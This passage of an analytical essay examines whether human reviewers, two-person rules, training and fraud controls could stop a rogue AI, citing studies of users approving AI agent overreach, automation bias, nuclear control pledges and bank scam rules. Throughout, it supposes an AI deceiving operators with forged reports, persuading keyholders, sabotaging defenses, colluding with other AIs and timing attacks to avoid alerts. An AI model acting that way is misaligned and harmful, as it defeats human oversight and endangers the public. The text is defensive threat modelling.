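In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) measured a figure for ordinary users close to the operator's 40 percent. In August 2026, 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised a simulated AI assistant through a day of 18 actions, including handling email and arranging a trip to the airport. Eleven actions were part of the assigned tasks. The other seven overreached, for example by reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass.

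One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, another AI model approved some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow," "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money.

| Group | People | Overreaching actions approved when asked | Share of all overreaching actions that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
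| Approved every action | 34 | 96 of 238 (40.3%) | 40.3% |
| Review by a model first | 44 | 142 of 308 (46.1%) | 46.1% |
| Wrote rules in advance | 35 | 133 of 199 (66.8%) | 60.4% |

In the group with model review, the model referred all seven overreaching actions to the participants, who had the final say and let nearly half of them through. If the model had blocked every action it referred, it would have stopped all seven, but also three actions that the tasks required.

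The people who wrote rules mostly put off the decision by choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Their 16 "never" rules blocked 31 overreaching actions without further decisions. The groups' approval rates aren't strictly comparable, because people in this group weren't asked about actions they had already allowed or forbidden. Still, more of the overreaching actions ran in this group than in the group asked to approve every action. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, so an operator's confidence in a procedure is poor evidence that it works.

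The 40.3 percent figure probably overstates how often people approve something clearly harmful. A call to the airport to confirm the flight accounted for 30 of the 96 approvals, and without it the rate falls to 32 percent. Nothing real was at stake, and participants spent only about eight seconds on each action. A trained operator responsible for a town's water supply would presumably take more care. On the other hand, the prompts described each action without recommending it, while a rogue AI would argue for approval.

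Reviewers do better when they can see how an action relates to what came before. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an AI agent send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only the request can't tell that the file contains the raw invoices.

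The researchers had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions, half of them about harmful requests. Volunteers approved 55 percent of the harmful requests when they saw an ordinary prompt, and 32.5 percent when they saw the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's actions. When the display also linked the relevant steps and showed their combined effect, approvals fell to 24.2 percent, though this further drop could be due to chance. With the added information, volunteers took about twice as long to decide, a median of 33 to 39 seconds instead of 16, and approved slightly fewer legitimate requests.

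Hossain and colleagues also built an automatic monitor that traces where the contents of a file came from. Letting it block actions cut the harmful effects of one AI agent from 43.3 to 5 percent, so the 5 percent assumed for the plant's software is realistic too. But the linked display gets its evidence from this monitor, so if the monitor misses something, the reviewer won't see it either.

Outside experiments, many people stop reviewing what AI agents do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 290 public reports of AI coding agents that had damaged, deleted or leaked files, or had weaknesses that could let this happen. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, actions were approved automatically, which some users allow to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't tell the user enough, typically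 because it showed a command but not how it would affect the files. Zhong and colleagues conclude that frequent, unclear prompts drive users to allow everything. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust in the agent.

These reports can't show how often user review works, because a user who refuses a harmful action has little reason to report it. They also don't show that software prevents harm more reliably than users do. Failures in the programs that run the agents, including their automatic safeguards, contributed to the incidents in 218 of the 290 reports, more than twice as many as failures of user review did.

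### Automation bias

Automation bias, like fatigue, can lead people to approve things they shouldn't. It is the tendency to rely on a computer's output instead of looking for other evidence. People may follow a wrong recommendation, or miss a problem because the computer didn't raise an alarm.

Psychologists studied automation bias in aviation long before there were AI agents. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in a flight simulator. When a false message reported an engine fire, all the pilots shut the engine down, although the other instruments showed no sign of fire. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simplified flying task. Some students had a computer aid that was usually right but failed to flag certain events. They responded correctly to only 59 percent of those events,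 compared with 97 percent for students without the aid.

A follow-up experiment published in 2000 found that pairs of people made these mistakes about as often as individuals. This weakens the case for a two-person rule if both operators watch the same screen.

The computers in these studies were wrong by accident, but a rogue AI could choose when to be wrong. An operator who had found its advice on chlorine reliable for a year would have good reason to trust it and no warning if the next recommendation was deliberately wrong, because past accuracy is evidence of an AI's ability but not of its intentions.

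### What people can add

The best-known example in favor of keeping people involved is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel. On 26 September 1983, he was on duty at a command center south of Moscow when a new satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more. His instructions were to report an attack to his superiors, but he told them it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he didn't fully trust the new system. Ground radar showed no missiles. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches.

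Petrov was deciding whether to report an attack, not whether to fire, and we don't know what his superiors would have done with such a report. But he rejected a warning that was valid by the system's own rules, and a program written to forward valid warnings would have passed it on. He later suggested that colleagues with purely military training would have done the same as the program. The case shows that a person can catch such an error, but not that most people would.

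People can also notice problems that the author of a rule didn't foresee. Suppose the plant's software limits how much chlorine the pump can add per hour, and engineers have halved the water flow for repairs. A normally safe amount would now produce twice the usual concentration of chlorine in the water. An operator who knows about the repairs could catch this, but the software would approve the request unless someone had tied the limit to the flow.

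The case against relying on people is that they tire, and that an AI could spend months winning one of them over. In short text conversations, AI systems have already been more persuasive than expert humans. An AI could also deceive operators about the facts. An operator whose only source is a forged laboratory report lacks the independent reasons Petrov had to doubt the satellites.

Software has different weaknesses, such as programming errors that a capable AI might find. That is an argument for requiring approval from both the software and a human operator, since an AI that has persuaded the operator still has to get past the software, and vice versa.

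### Promises of human control over nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons," according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said it was the first time the two countries had made this statement (White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

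The statement rules out a system that decides by itself to launch. It doesn't cover how the human gets information, so a president who ordered a strike because an AI had faked an attack would still be in control in the statement's sense. Some other commitments, collected by the Arms Control Association, are broader.

| Commitment | What humans are to control |
|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | All actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use |
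| United States and China, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| US Congress, defense act for fiscal year 2025 | Carrying out the president's decisions |
| China, November 2025 | All relevant weapons systems |
| India, February 2026 | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons |
| United States, May 2026 | Informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |

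The word "informing" matters most against a deceptive AI because it covers the warnings and assessments that reach the president. But a human who passes on an AI's assessment without checking it could arguably satisfy this wording. Russia says human judgment plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces, and Pakistan supports the general principle. However, the association reports that the nuclear powers have no agreed definitions and are not discussing how to implement or enforce the principle.

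Diplomacy since then has added little detail. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and open a channel for serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it wasn't clear which incidents would qualify. In November, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to the US treasury secretary, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes beyond nuclear weapons, but "involved" is weaker than "control." Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

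On the same trip, Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no time frame and made no arms-control commitments, according to Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. The United States and China also declined to sign 20 principles on military AI at a 2026 summit in Spain. Of the 85 countries present, 35 signed the principles, which included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*.

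These promises are still worth having because they make it harder for a government to justify automating a launch. But they address the danger of a machine acting without a person, and countering a rogue AI that works through people would require a different remedy.

### When a person helps

A person adds the most security when they can stop an action but can't release one that another check has blocked. An AI that persuades such a person can only get them not to step in. For example, if a pump needs a code from headquarters for any dose above the safe limit, nobody on shift can raise that limit.

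The reviewer also needs information that doesn't come from the AI. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Their system recorded what the agent had done instead of relying on the agent's account.

Using that information takes time, which limits how many requests one person can review. At 33 seconds each, 500 requests would take more than four and a half hours. Zhong and colleagues reduce the number of requests by holding an agent's file changes in a temporary area, where the user can review them together and discard mistakes. On 112 routine tasks, the agents needed fewer interactions with the user and succeeded just as often. This method doesn't work for irreversible actions, such as leaking a password or poisoning a town, so those need a careful decision beforehand.

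Limiting the reviewer's contact with the AI should help too, though neither approval experiment tested this. The AI could submit each request on a fixed form instead of in conversation, and the plant could rotate reviewers so that none of them has months to form a relationship with it. But the operators who work with the AI every day know best what a normal request looks like. The plant could let these operators propose changes and have someone who never deals with the AI approve the changes.

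The decision to launch nuclear weapons meets few of these conditions. The American president can order a launch alone, may have only minutes to decide after a warning of attack, and has to rely on reports from warning systems and advisers.

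## Protecting the people of a whole society

A two-person rule at one water plant doesn't protect the plant in the next town. According to Premise 5, societies can't adopt such rules widely enough to stop a rogue AI, which can choose among many targets.

If each of 100 independent sites has two keyholders, and each keyholder independently has a 10 percent chance of giving in, the safeguard at each site fails one time in 100. The chance that at least one site fails is then 1 − 0.99^100, or 63 percent. Reducing that to 1 percent requires a failure rate of about one in 10,000 at each site, which takes four keyholders per site instead of two, all deciding independently.

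This calculation assumes that an attempt at one site doesn't alert the others. In the earlier two-keyholder example, each attempt had a 1 percent chance of success and a 33 percent chance of being reported. If the AI tries the sites one after another, and the first report puts them all on guard, its chance of getting into any site is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.33), or about 3 percent. Adding a third keyholder at every site, without sharing reports, would leave the chance at 9.5 percent. Sharing reports therefore protects the sites better than adding a third keyholder, provided somebody acts on the reports. If defenders act on only one report in 20, the AI's chance is about 35 percent. An AI could also avoid most of the risk of a report alerting other sites by approaching them all on the same morning.

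The calculation also assumes that the safeguards fail independently. If all 100 shared one flaw and could only fail together, the chance of any failure would be just 1 percent, but the AI would then get into all 100 sites. An attacker who needs five sites would therefore have a 1 percent chance of success if the safeguards shared a flaw, but only a 0.3 percent chance if they failed independently. Independent safeguards are a good defense against an attacker who needs many sites, but not against one who needs a single site.

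### Sites where one failure could be enough

Poisoned water can kill many people in one town, but officials can shut off the supply and warn other towns. A contagious pathogen is harder to contain once it is out. In the United States, the Federal Select Agent Program regulates the laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens and toxins. At the end of 2024, 230 organizations were registered with the program. Of these, 119 were registered for the agents with the greatest potential for deliberate mass harm, including those that cause anthrax, plague and Ebola. Eight had laboratories at the highest level of biological containment. The program had approved 8,902 people to handle the listed agents, an average of about 39 per organization.

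The table gives the chance that at least one site fails if an AI tries them all. The failure rates are assumptions.

| Sites | Each fails 1 time in 100 | 1 time in 1,000 | 1 time in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (highest containment) | 8% | 0.8% | 0.08% |
| 119 (most dangerous agents) | 70% | 11% | 1.2% |
| 230 (all registered) | 90% | 21% | 2.3% |

The number of sites where one theft could start a pandemic is probably well below 119. Some of the most dangerous agents, such as anthrax, don't spread easily between people, and others, such as foot-and-mouth disease, mainly affect livestock. A thief would also need to be able to grow and release the pathogen, a skill Aum Shinrikyo lacked.

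But these figures cover only one country, and the agents are also found outside registered laboratories. Laboratories reported identifying them 1,484 times in 2024, mostly in samples from patients, and roughly a quarter of the reports came from laboratories outside the program. Those laboratories must register, destroy the sample or transfer it to a registered laboratory.

In 2024 the program received no reports of theft and nine reports of losses, all of which it passed to the FBI. That is reassuring about ordinary crime, but it doesn't show how the staff would respond to a skilled recruiter, since we don't know whether anyone tried to recruit them. The FBI checks applicants by searching electronic records, and repeats the search every three years. In 2024 it identified 18 people whom the law bars from access, seven of them because they were in the country unlawfully. Like other background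 checks, the search does little against deception.

### Training people to notice deception

Employers commonly respond to deception by training their staff to recognize it. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyzed a trial of such training among 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical center. The center randomly divided the employees into five groups and, in 2023, sent each employee one simulated phishing email a month for eight months. Employees in the control group who clicked the link saw only an error page. In the other four groups, anyone who clicked got a lesson, either a page to read or an interactive exercise.

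The trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The content of the email mattered far more, with fewer than 2 percent clicking on a message about their Outlook password and 31 percent on one about vacation policy. By the end, 56 percent of employees had clicked at least once, including hundreds who had ignored the first seven emails. The center's compulsory annual security course made no detectable difference either, as employees who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had taken it a year before.

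One reason for the small benefit is that few people took the lessons seriously. More than half of the lessons ended within 10 seconds, and employees completed only 24 percent of them. Those who finished an interactive lesson were 19 percent less likely to click later. They may have been more careful to begin with, but employees who finished the page of text showed no such improvement, which suggests the interactive lesson itself helped.

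Suppose 20 people have access to a system and an AI sends each of them an email that fools 10 percent of untrained staff. The chance that at least one of them is fooled is 88 percent. If training lowers the rate to 8.3 percent, the chance is still 82 percent.

The trial counted clicks but not reports to the security team, so it doesn't show whether training makes people more likely to raise the alarm. It also tested whether people can recognize a suspicious email, which is hard when the email is convincing. Staff still need to learn a rule to call headquarters before any unusual chlorine dose, but they can follow it without suspecting anything.

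### Safeguards that work on people who are fooled

A passkey is a login key stored on a phone or computer. Like the hardware keys described earlier, it protects its owner from fake websites even when the owner is fooled by them. The FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry group that promotes passkeys, estimated in May 2026 that 5 billion were in use. An earlier count, reported in Mobile ID World's *FIDO Alliance Reports 3 Billion Passkeys in Use*, was 3 billion. In the alliance's survey of 11,000 consumers in ten countries, 75 percent had enabled a passkey.

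Passkeys reached a large share of internet users within a few years, which is good evidence against premise 5 as far as adoption goes. There is less evidence of how much crime they prevent. The 93 percent success rate that Mobile ID World reports is for signing in, not for stopping fraud. A passkey also can't protect somebody who logs in correctly and then sends money to a criminal.

Total fraud losses have kept rising. The British figures below come from UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) and, for authorized payments, from Seers's Reuters report on the same data. The American totals come from Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026), the figures for types of crime from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), and the AI figure from SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026). Some of the categories overlap.

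| Country | Kind of loss | 2025 total |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | All payment fraud | £1.28 billion |
| Britain | Payments that victims authorized themselves | £576.4 million |
| United States | All reported cybercrime | $20.9 billion |
| United States | Fraud | $17.7 billion |
| United States | Investment fraud | $8.6 billion |
| United States | Business email compromise | $3 billion |
| United States | Complaints related to AI | $893 million |

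Total losses rose by 4 percent in Britain and 26 percent in the United States. AI-related complaints made up about 4 percent of the American total. The true share is probably higher, because many victims can't tell whether an AI wrote a message or imitated a voice.

British banks have several defenses against payments that customers are tricked into making. Before sending the money, the bank compares the name the customer typed with the name on the receiving account. If a clerk at a water company tries to pay its chlorine supplier and the account belongs to somebody else, she gets a warning. Banks can also delay a suspicious payment, which gives the customer time to think and the bank time to investigate.

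UK Finance reports that losses from false invoices, impersonation and fake orders from chief executives fell to record lows in 2025, while losses from purchase, investment and romance scams reached record highs. It credits the falls to prevention and customer education. We would also expect this pattern if name checks worked, because they can expose a criminal who pretends to be a known supplier, but not one who persuades a victim to pay a new romantic partner whose name matches the account.

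Since October 2024, British banks and payment firms have also had to repay most victims of these scams, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks each pay half, which gives the receiving bank a reason to look for criminals among its own customers. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the payments regulator commissioned, found that scam losses on the main payment system were about 21 percent lower in the rule's first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Banks' additional costs were £44 million to £56 million a year.

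This seems to conflict with the figures Seers reports, in which authorized-payment losses rose by 19 percent in 2025. The figures differ mostly because UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counts it when the payment happened. Victims of investment scams may take a long time to realize they have lost money, so many claims closed in 2025 probably concern payments made before the rule took effect. For the same reason, the 21 percent fall may shrink as victims file more claims.

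The evaluation also had no control group, because the rule applied to every firm at once. But losses fell most at the firms that had the highest fraud rates beforehand, as one would expect if the rule caused the fall. Some criminals may have switched to payments the rule doesn't cover, such as transfers to cryptocurrency exchanges. Banks strengthened several controls during the same period, so the 21 percent figure doesn't show how much name checks or delays achieved on their own.

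Only 24 percent of consumers had heard of the rule, so its effect can't have depended much on their behavior. The rule gave the firms that run the payment system a reason to improve it. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* reports no evidence that customers became reckless, as critics had predicted they would if banks covered their losses. Firms rejected only 3 percent of claims because the customer had been careless, according to later figures (Payment Systems Regulator, 2026).

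The rule took effect about ten months after regulators finalized it, so a government can impose a safeguard on a whole industry fairly quickly. But a 21 percent reduction is much less useful against irreversible harm, such as a pandemic, which reimbursement can't undo. If a reduction of that size lowered the failure rate at each of 100 sites from 1 percent to 0.79 percent, the chance of at least one failure would fall only from 63 to 55 percent.

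### A personal AI to resist persuasion

Passkeys and name checks don't help against an AI that gives people reasons to act. Vitalik Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* proposes a defense against persuasion. *AI 2027* is a scenario by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several coauthors. In its worse ending, a misaligned AI wins the trust of companies and governments, then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030.

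Buterin objects that the leading AI in the scenario becomes enormously powerful while everybody else's defenses barely improve. He wants people to have a loyal AI running on their own devices. A superintelligent persuader would then have to convince a person helped by an analyzer only slightly less capable than itself. His example is Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone. He also wants people to get their information from a wider variety of sources, so that no single system controls what they believe.

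He accepts that giving everyone such an assistant would be very difficult on the scenario's schedule, so he would start with the people who make the most important decisions, including politicians, civil servants and programmers. He also thinks defenses don't have to be perfect, because an AI that already holds a powerful position has a good reason not to try an attack that would probably fail at least in part.

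Kokotajlo (2025) replies in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that nobody may be able to build a trustworthy assistant. In the scenario's worse ending, developers never learn how to make AI loyal to anyone. The leading American company has absorbed or beaten its domestic rivals, and its Chinese competitor's AI is also misaligned. No loyal system is therefore nearly as capable as the persuader.

In the comments on Kokotajlo's post, the AI researcher Abram Demski adds that the defenses would come from AI. If all the best systems were allied against people, they could fail to produce a crucial defense or produce a poor one. Demski doubts that having hundreds of AI companies would be enough, because they would all train their systems with similar methods and data, which could make the systems fail together.

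Eliezer Yudkowsky argues from the example of AI-induced psychosis, asking where the AI is that could talk people out of it and why nobody built one beforehand. His point about speed is fair, since defenders often act only after people have been harmed. But the example doesn't show that such a defense is impossible, and nobody had an incentive to build it like the one British banks now have to stop scams.

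Two other commenters, Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden, are more hopeful about some of these problems. Davidson argues that an AI that withheld defenses would risk exposing itself. Its developers could ask it for the 50 most promising defenses and ask human experts for their own list. If the experts listed an excellent idea that the AI had left out, that would be some evidence of sabotage. He doubts a company would make this much effort.

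Kokotajlo answers that people would disagree about what the omission meant. He says that outsiders can already think of ways OpenAI could limit its own power, but that the company's failure to adopt them hasn't produced a consensus that it is dangerous. Finnveden thinks the comparison would have a substantial effect if the developer's whole staff supported it, and Kokotajlo agrees that this would be a different situation.

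Finnveden and Davidson disagree about whether several misaligned AIs would be safer than one. Finnveden expects that the AIs could cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. Davidson replies that any one of them could make a deal with people and inform on the others. Davidson also thinks that defenders could safely be six months behind, because an AI would need years to build the physical infrastructure for a takeover.

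Kokotajlo's and Demski's replies are strong objections to an assistant that has to out-argue a superintelligence, but weaker objections to a simple one. A simple assistant could tell the plant operator that a message came from a new address and asks for a dose nobody has ever ordered, then show the number for headquarters. A model trained years before any dangerous AI existed could do this, and so could ordinary software. If everyone used the same assistant, though, one flaw or corrupted update could affect all of its users, so the variety Buterin wants in information sources would be useful in assistants too.

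A bigger difficulty is that people may ignore the assistant, much as participants in Yan's experiment approved nearly half of the overreaching actions that a second model had referred to them. Someone under a chatbot's influence may not install a program meant to counter it. Buterin himself describes the existing projects as scattered pilots. Automatic screening doesn't depend on the target's cooperation, and the banking industry has had a more encouraging result with it. UK Finance reports that detection of fraudulent advertisements rose by 30 percent when banks shared their intelligence with a major online platform.

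### What protection costs

Employers could detect more recruits by monitoring their staff's messages, finances and friendships. This may be acceptable for a few thousand people who handle deadly pathogens and know the conditions when they take the job, but monitoring a whole population would be a serious loss of liberty. It could also help the attacker, who could use a database of people's debts and affairs to blackmail them. Buterin similarly warns that a powerful AI could take over centralized defenses and use them to attack. He would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves." Kokotajlo replies that we sometimes have to hunt the wolves, just as society catches murderers because it can't give everyone body armor.

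Safeguards also slow down legitimate work, and the delays add up when every site has them. In the earlier example of a plant that needs approval from both software and an operator, about one legitimate request in seven failed. If 10,000 plants each made one urgent request a year, the rule would block more than 1,400 of those requests. Regulators who require such a rule everywhere should also require an emergency procedure, such as letting operators raise the dose immediately up to a safe limit.

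A quarter of the people in the passkey survey hadn't enabled one. The real share is probably higher, because the interviews took place online and missed people without internet access (FIDO Alliance, *The State of Passkeys 2026*, 2026). A bank that accepts only passkeys shuts these people out, but if it lets them reset a password by phone, attackers can use that route too. Checking identity in person avoids both problems, but it requires branches and staff.

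The hardest side effect to measure is the loss of ordinary trust. Ho and colleagues cite earlier research in which phishing exercises caused stress and fatigue, although employees in some studies liked them. If people learn to doubt every call, they will also doubt a real call from a hospital or a real warning not to drink the water. Name checks and passkeys have an advantage because they don't require people to suspect one another. Frontier Economics found that stronger controls made some payments slower or more troublesome, but saw limited evidence of wider harm to consumers or businesses. Fraud also damages trust, so doing nothing would do harm too.

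A watchful person can still be useful if the task is narrow, as it is in bank branches. Under a British scheme, branch staff call the police when a customer seems to be the victim of a scam. In one case, two customers who had already paid a roofing company £16,000 came back to withdraw another £15,000 while the roofers waited outside in a van. Police arrested both roofers. In 2025, the scheme led to 12,034 emergency calls and 136 arrests and, according to UK Finance, saved customers £58.8 million, or about £4,900 per call. This approach suits large withdrawals at a counter but would be far too slow for every online payment.

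### Fewer people with dangerous access

Protecting only the people with dangerous access is much cheaper than protecting everyone. At $1,000 per person a year, a program would cost about $9 million for the 8,902 people approved to handle dangerous pathogens and toxins in the United States, and about $340 billion for the whole American population. The smaller program could also include measures that nobody would apply to a whole country, such as a second keyholder for every freezer and regular fake bribe offers to test people.

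A government can also reduce the number of sites. The number of organizations registered with the Federal Select Agent Program fell from 291 in 2015 to 230 in 2024. All three that withdrew in 2024 did so because they no longer needed the agents. Approved transfers of the agents fell from 463 to 231 over the same period, which left fewer shipments to divert.

Closing sites reduces risk most, proportionally, when the remaining ones are well protected. If each site has a one in 100 chance of failing, going from 291 sites to 230 lowers the chance of at least one failure only from 95 to 90 percent. If each has a one in 10,000 chance, the same closures lower it from 2.9 to 2.3 percent, a drop of about a fifth, which matches the share of sites closed. Closing most of the sites can help even where protection is mediocre. With only ten sites, the chance of at least one failure is about 10 percent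 if each has a one in 100 chance of failing, and about 1 percent if each has a one in 1,000 chance.

But 29 percent of the registered organizations belong to state and local governments, and many of their laboratories presumably diagnose disease. Closing them could delay the discovery of an outbreak, including one that an AI caused. Fewer laboratories would also mean less research on vaccines and treatments.

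Reducing access doesn't protect against every kind of recruitment. Anyone can rent a server for an AI, so the potential human allies in Karnofsky's scenario can't be narrowed to a short list. Politicians and officials need protection from persuasion even if they never enter a laboratory, so Buterin has good reason to put them first.

Premise 5 is weakest for the most dangerous pathogens, because a government has to protect only a few hundred sites and already knows where they are. It is stronger for water supplies, since every town needs one. If a country had 50,000 water plants and the safeguards at each failed one time in 10,000, an AI that tried them all could expect to succeed at about five. Small dosing pumps may be the most practical protection for so many plants, because a regulator can require manufacturers to build the limit into every new pump, and the limit works even where staff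 never learned the rules.
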